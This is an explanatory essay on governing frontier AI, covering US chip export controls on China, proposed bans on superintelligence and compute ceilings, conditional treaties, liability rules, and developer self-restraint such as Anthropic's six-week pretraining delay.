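On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published a rule restricting chip exports to China based on the chips' performance. A chip's score was the number of operations it could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The requirement applied to every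 buyer in China, civilian or military, and officials would normally refuse a licence.

The department said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and violate human rights. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained the logic at the time: if military-civil fusion meant Washington could not separate Chinese military buyers from civilian ones, the only reliable way to keep chips from the army was to stop selling them to China altogether.

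Like the 1922 Allied rules for German aircraft, the American rule used performance as a proxy for military usefulness and applied that test to a distrusted country. It had a similar weakness, because Nvidia could comply by designing the A800 and H800 with slower connections between chips but enough computing speed for large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed connection speed from its test, so slowing the connections no longer exempted a powerful chip.

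China's government accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, arguing that they had reduced American companies' sales and encouraged Chinese rivals. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the growth of Chinese rivals would also make verification harder, because outsiders would have more trouble counting chips that China makes for itself than chips it imports. The controls also deny access to civilian scientists for reasons unrelated to their work, while a military buyer may still find smuggled chips or rent computing abroad.

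Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, supports strong export controls. Scher and Thiergart argue that if controls keep advanced chips in a few countries, a future agreement will need the cooperation of fewer governments.

The policy has changed repeatedly since then. In 2025 the Trump administration first blocked and then allowed exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider individual applications to sell China chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips included Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit set in 2022. Applications for more powerful chips still faced a presumption of refusal.

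The January 2026 rule also partly restored the purpose test by requiring Chinese buyers of the newly eligible chips to agree not to use them for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export and could confirm how powerful they were. Checking whether a buyer kept its promise would require the kind of access inside China that American officials had lacked before 2022.

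## Would banning a category of AI capability solve the problem?

Outsiders can rarely tell civilian AI development from military development, so one appealing option is to ban the riskiest kinds outright, as the test ban did with peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). Most people who propose such bans worry more about AI that nobody can control than about a rival's hidden plans, but their bans, like the test ban, would apply regardless of a developer's stated purpose.

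### What the proposals would forbid

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures.

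The statement would be hard to apply as a rule because it describes a result. Until a superintelligence exists, an inspector could ask only whether a developer was trying to build one, which would again be a test of purpose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids the need to prove intent by presuming it. The treaty limits training, and anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that exceeded them without authorisation to train a model for cancer research could not defend itself by proving that this was its only aim.

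The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report all code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

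These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. People could keep using models that already existed.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so to reach the upper limit in secret they would need:

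10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

At half the chips' theoretical speed, which is more realistic, this would take four years. But the same chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, so a developer could hide a medium-sized run far more easily than a large one.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) prefer a conditional treaty, which would make nothing illegal until auditors had reached a verdict. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of its models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if it judged the risks unacceptable.

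The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and differ in what would happen above them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would let only a single multinational consortium develop models above 10^24 FLOP, while Tolga Bilge would ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

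On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The allegedly unlawful practices include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

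The nonprofits cite the companies' own warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their case doesn't depend on showing that any company means harm. No court had ruled by 13 November. An order would bind only the companies the nonprofits sued, and those companies' Chinese competitors could carry on.

### Three candidates for a ban

The ban on PNEs has a boundary that observers can recognise without asking about purpose, and it cost its members little that they still wanted. Three possible AI bans compare with it as follows:

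| | Training above a compute ceiling | Models that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Models specialised in dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others see a violation? | Usually, while large runs need thousands of chips | Only by testing the model | Publication, yes; private training, hardly |
| Could the rule avoid mentioning purpose? | Yes, with a number | Mostly, with a standard test | Mostly, with a list of excluded data |
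| Civilian value lost | Very high | High | Moderate |
| Who might consent? | Neither the United States nor China at present | Probably few states with strong cyber forces | Perhaps many, with exceptions for biodefence |

A compute ceiling comes closest to the test ban in what inspectors would have to establish, but the sacrifices it requires are the least similar. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They also say that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

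Scher and colleagues think that political leaders would consent if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. Fear could reduce demand for larger AI models, as poor economics did for PNEs. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. But the institute is campaigning for the ban, and Swenson describes President Trump as a proponent of rapid AI development to stay ahead of China. She adds that Democrats, who have just won back control of Congress, want more regulation.

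A ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously would be harder to enforce. Regulators could define the ability without mentioning purpose, for example as breaking into a standard practice network with no human help. But a developer might then have an employee approve each step, which would take the system outside the ban while making it hardly less dangerous. A government would also have to hand over its models for testing, and a rival would most want to test those the government was least willing to give up.

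The ban would also come late. Vetted security testers already use such models. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits for Firefox, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

Pathogen models are the most promising of the three. A rule could forbid developers to publish a model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people. Evo 2's developers chose to leave these genomes out of its training data. Anyone can see when a model has been published, and specialists could test whether it was suspiciously good at predicting how such viruses behave. Vaccine designers and people who track outbreaks would lose a useful tool, but the rule would not affect most of the economy.

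Such a rule would do little to restrain state programmes. Many specialised models are small enough to train on modest hardware, and a military laboratory would have no reason to publish one. Governments that study biological defence would probably also ask for an exception. The rule's main benefit would be to make dangerous designs harder for individuals and small groups to obtain. It might do this reasonably well, at least until general models could do the same job as specialised ones.

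### Abilities that nobody aimed at

Unlike a ban on using nuclear explosions to dig canals, a ban on an AI capability would be easy for a company to break by accident, because developers train general models for many tasks at once and discover some of the models' abilities only afterwards.

A compute ceiling partly answers this objection because it applies before anyone knows what a model can do. Scher and colleagues consider this timing essential because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks.

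Conditional treaties rely instead on tests that are not yet good enough to certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. They also cite Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a pass proves much less.

Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was a harmless version of this. Governments that waited for such evidence before applying a treaty would usually be judging last year's models, and might still get no clear answer.

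Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety before continuing. Iran accepted a similar burden of proof in 2015 for detonators with civilian uses. Under the proposal, unclear evidence would count against the developer, but the auditors would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

### More efficient training

Compute ceilings also weaken as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year:

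computation needed after t years = computation needed today ÷ 3^t

At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in about 4.2 years, and training it would no longer require an inspector's approval. Progress may also have sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before. If efficiency gains also doubled their pace, to ninefold a year, the same change would take about two years.

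The limits on German aircraft in the 1920s failed because ordinary airliners outgrew them. A compute ceiling would fail in the opposite direction, because dangerous models would become small enough to fall below it while it still blocked large civilian ones.

One reply is to keep lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review it, and other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. The draft treaty would let its chief administrator change the limits immediately in an emergency, but either the United States or China could reject the change after thirty days. Lower limits would also require governments to monitor smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring might eventually have to include ordinary consumers' computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible.

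They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. A single invention can greatly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Research is much harder to observe than a data centre. The draft's supporters point out that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research, whatever purpose the developer gave.

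The list is a sensible way to avoid arguments about purpose, but it covers only the runs that inspectors see. Scher and colleagues want to leave room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But an engineer who finds a faster way to train a driving system may also have found a faster way to train a general model, since both may use the same mathematics. To decide whether she was doing forbidden research, officials might have to ask what she was trying to achieve.

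### Defenders and safety researchers

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the same AI systems, properly directed, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A ban would stop those tools from improving. Countries that gave up peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) did not face this problem, because none of them needed PNEs to defend against another country's.

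In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage at first. Defenders might be able to use AI to secure every power grid and hospital, but only after AI capable of attacking them exists.

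Under the draft treaty, defenders and attackers would both keep the models they have. If everyone complied, this might favour defenders, who would gain time to repair old software before stronger models appeared. But if one government secretly trained a better model, defenders who had obeyed the rules would fall behind. The objection is therefore strongest for capabilities such as cyber, where violations are very hard to detect.

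An exception for safety research looks easier to justify, since researchers may need to study powerful models to learn how to control them, but it could also defeat the ban. In 1996, disarmament groups feared that a clause permitting nuclear explosions with "no military benefit" would give weapons laboratories a reason to keep working. An AI laboratory could likewise claim to be building a forbidden model only to study its dangers, and the model would be as capable as one built for any other purpose.

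Safety research and commercial development also use many of the same methods. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. The method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also helped turn language models into popular products. An official who could approve only research with no commercial or military benefit would struggle to find any.

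The draft treaty has no general exception for safety research above its limits. Researchers could study existing models and train new ones below the ceiling with approved methods. However, the presumption about superintelligence applies only to work that the treaty's technical body has not authorised. This suggests the body could sometimes authorise work above the limits, and a laboratory seeking authorisation would almost certainly cite safety. The United States and China could each veto such a decision, much as any party can block a peaceful nuclear explosion under the test ban.

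Bilge proposes that one international laboratory build the most powerful permitted models and study how to make them safe. This would spare governments from comparing rival laboratories' motives, but they would have to agree on who ran it. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for nuclear energy failed before reaching that stage.

### Rules about conduct

Governments can regulate what people do with an AI capability instead of banning it. Breaking into a hospital's computers is illegal whether or not the intruder uses AI, and a prosecutor doesn't have to decide whether the model was a defensive tool. States could also promise not to attack one another's power grids, even if they don't agree on which models they may own.

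The main drawback of conduct rules is that they usually take effect after the harm. A bank can often restore its records after an intrusion, but nobody can undo the release of a biological virus once it has begun to spread. Conduct rules therefore work better for most cyberattacks than for biological threats.

Liability has the same limitation, although the prospect of paying for damage can make companies careful in advance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A court applying this standard would look at a company's precautions and could ignore its motives. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone would not be enough.

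One reason is that a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although everyone else would want it to.

Some conduct rules apply before anyone is hurt. Amodei suggests legislation requiring companies to assess risks, submit models to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. An evaluator with that access could check the company's records to see whether it had waited, without knowing why it built the model.

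For companies under one government, these rules seem more practical than a capability ban. They would do less to reassure a rival state such as China, whose officials would have little reason to trust evaluators who answered to American law. The rules also mostly regulate how a company develops a dangerous model rather than prevent it from developing one. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but officials would then face the same difficult judgements as the auditors under a conditional treaty.

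### Restraint by developers

Companies can also hold back without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

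Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, tried to estimate how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the progress would continue because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold.

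Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies applied them to every new model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays accumulate because each new model helps to develop the next. They don't accumulate very fast, because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculating that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain.

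These estimates measure only lost time. Six weeks of better security could still matter if it stopped someone from stealing the model, and the release pause might prevent some misuse without slowing research. But a few weeks is very little for anyone who thinks, as Lifland does, that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the restraint is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, who could in principle check its computing records. Six weeks is also a considerable sacrifice in a field where, according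 to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Even if a leading company is sincere, a slower race can protect its position. The company can also abandon its restraint at any time, whereas doing so under a treaty or law would at least be a violation.

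Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. To follow that plan, American officials would have to judge whether China was stalling, bargaining or determined to race, which they could not learn from a ceiling on training compute.
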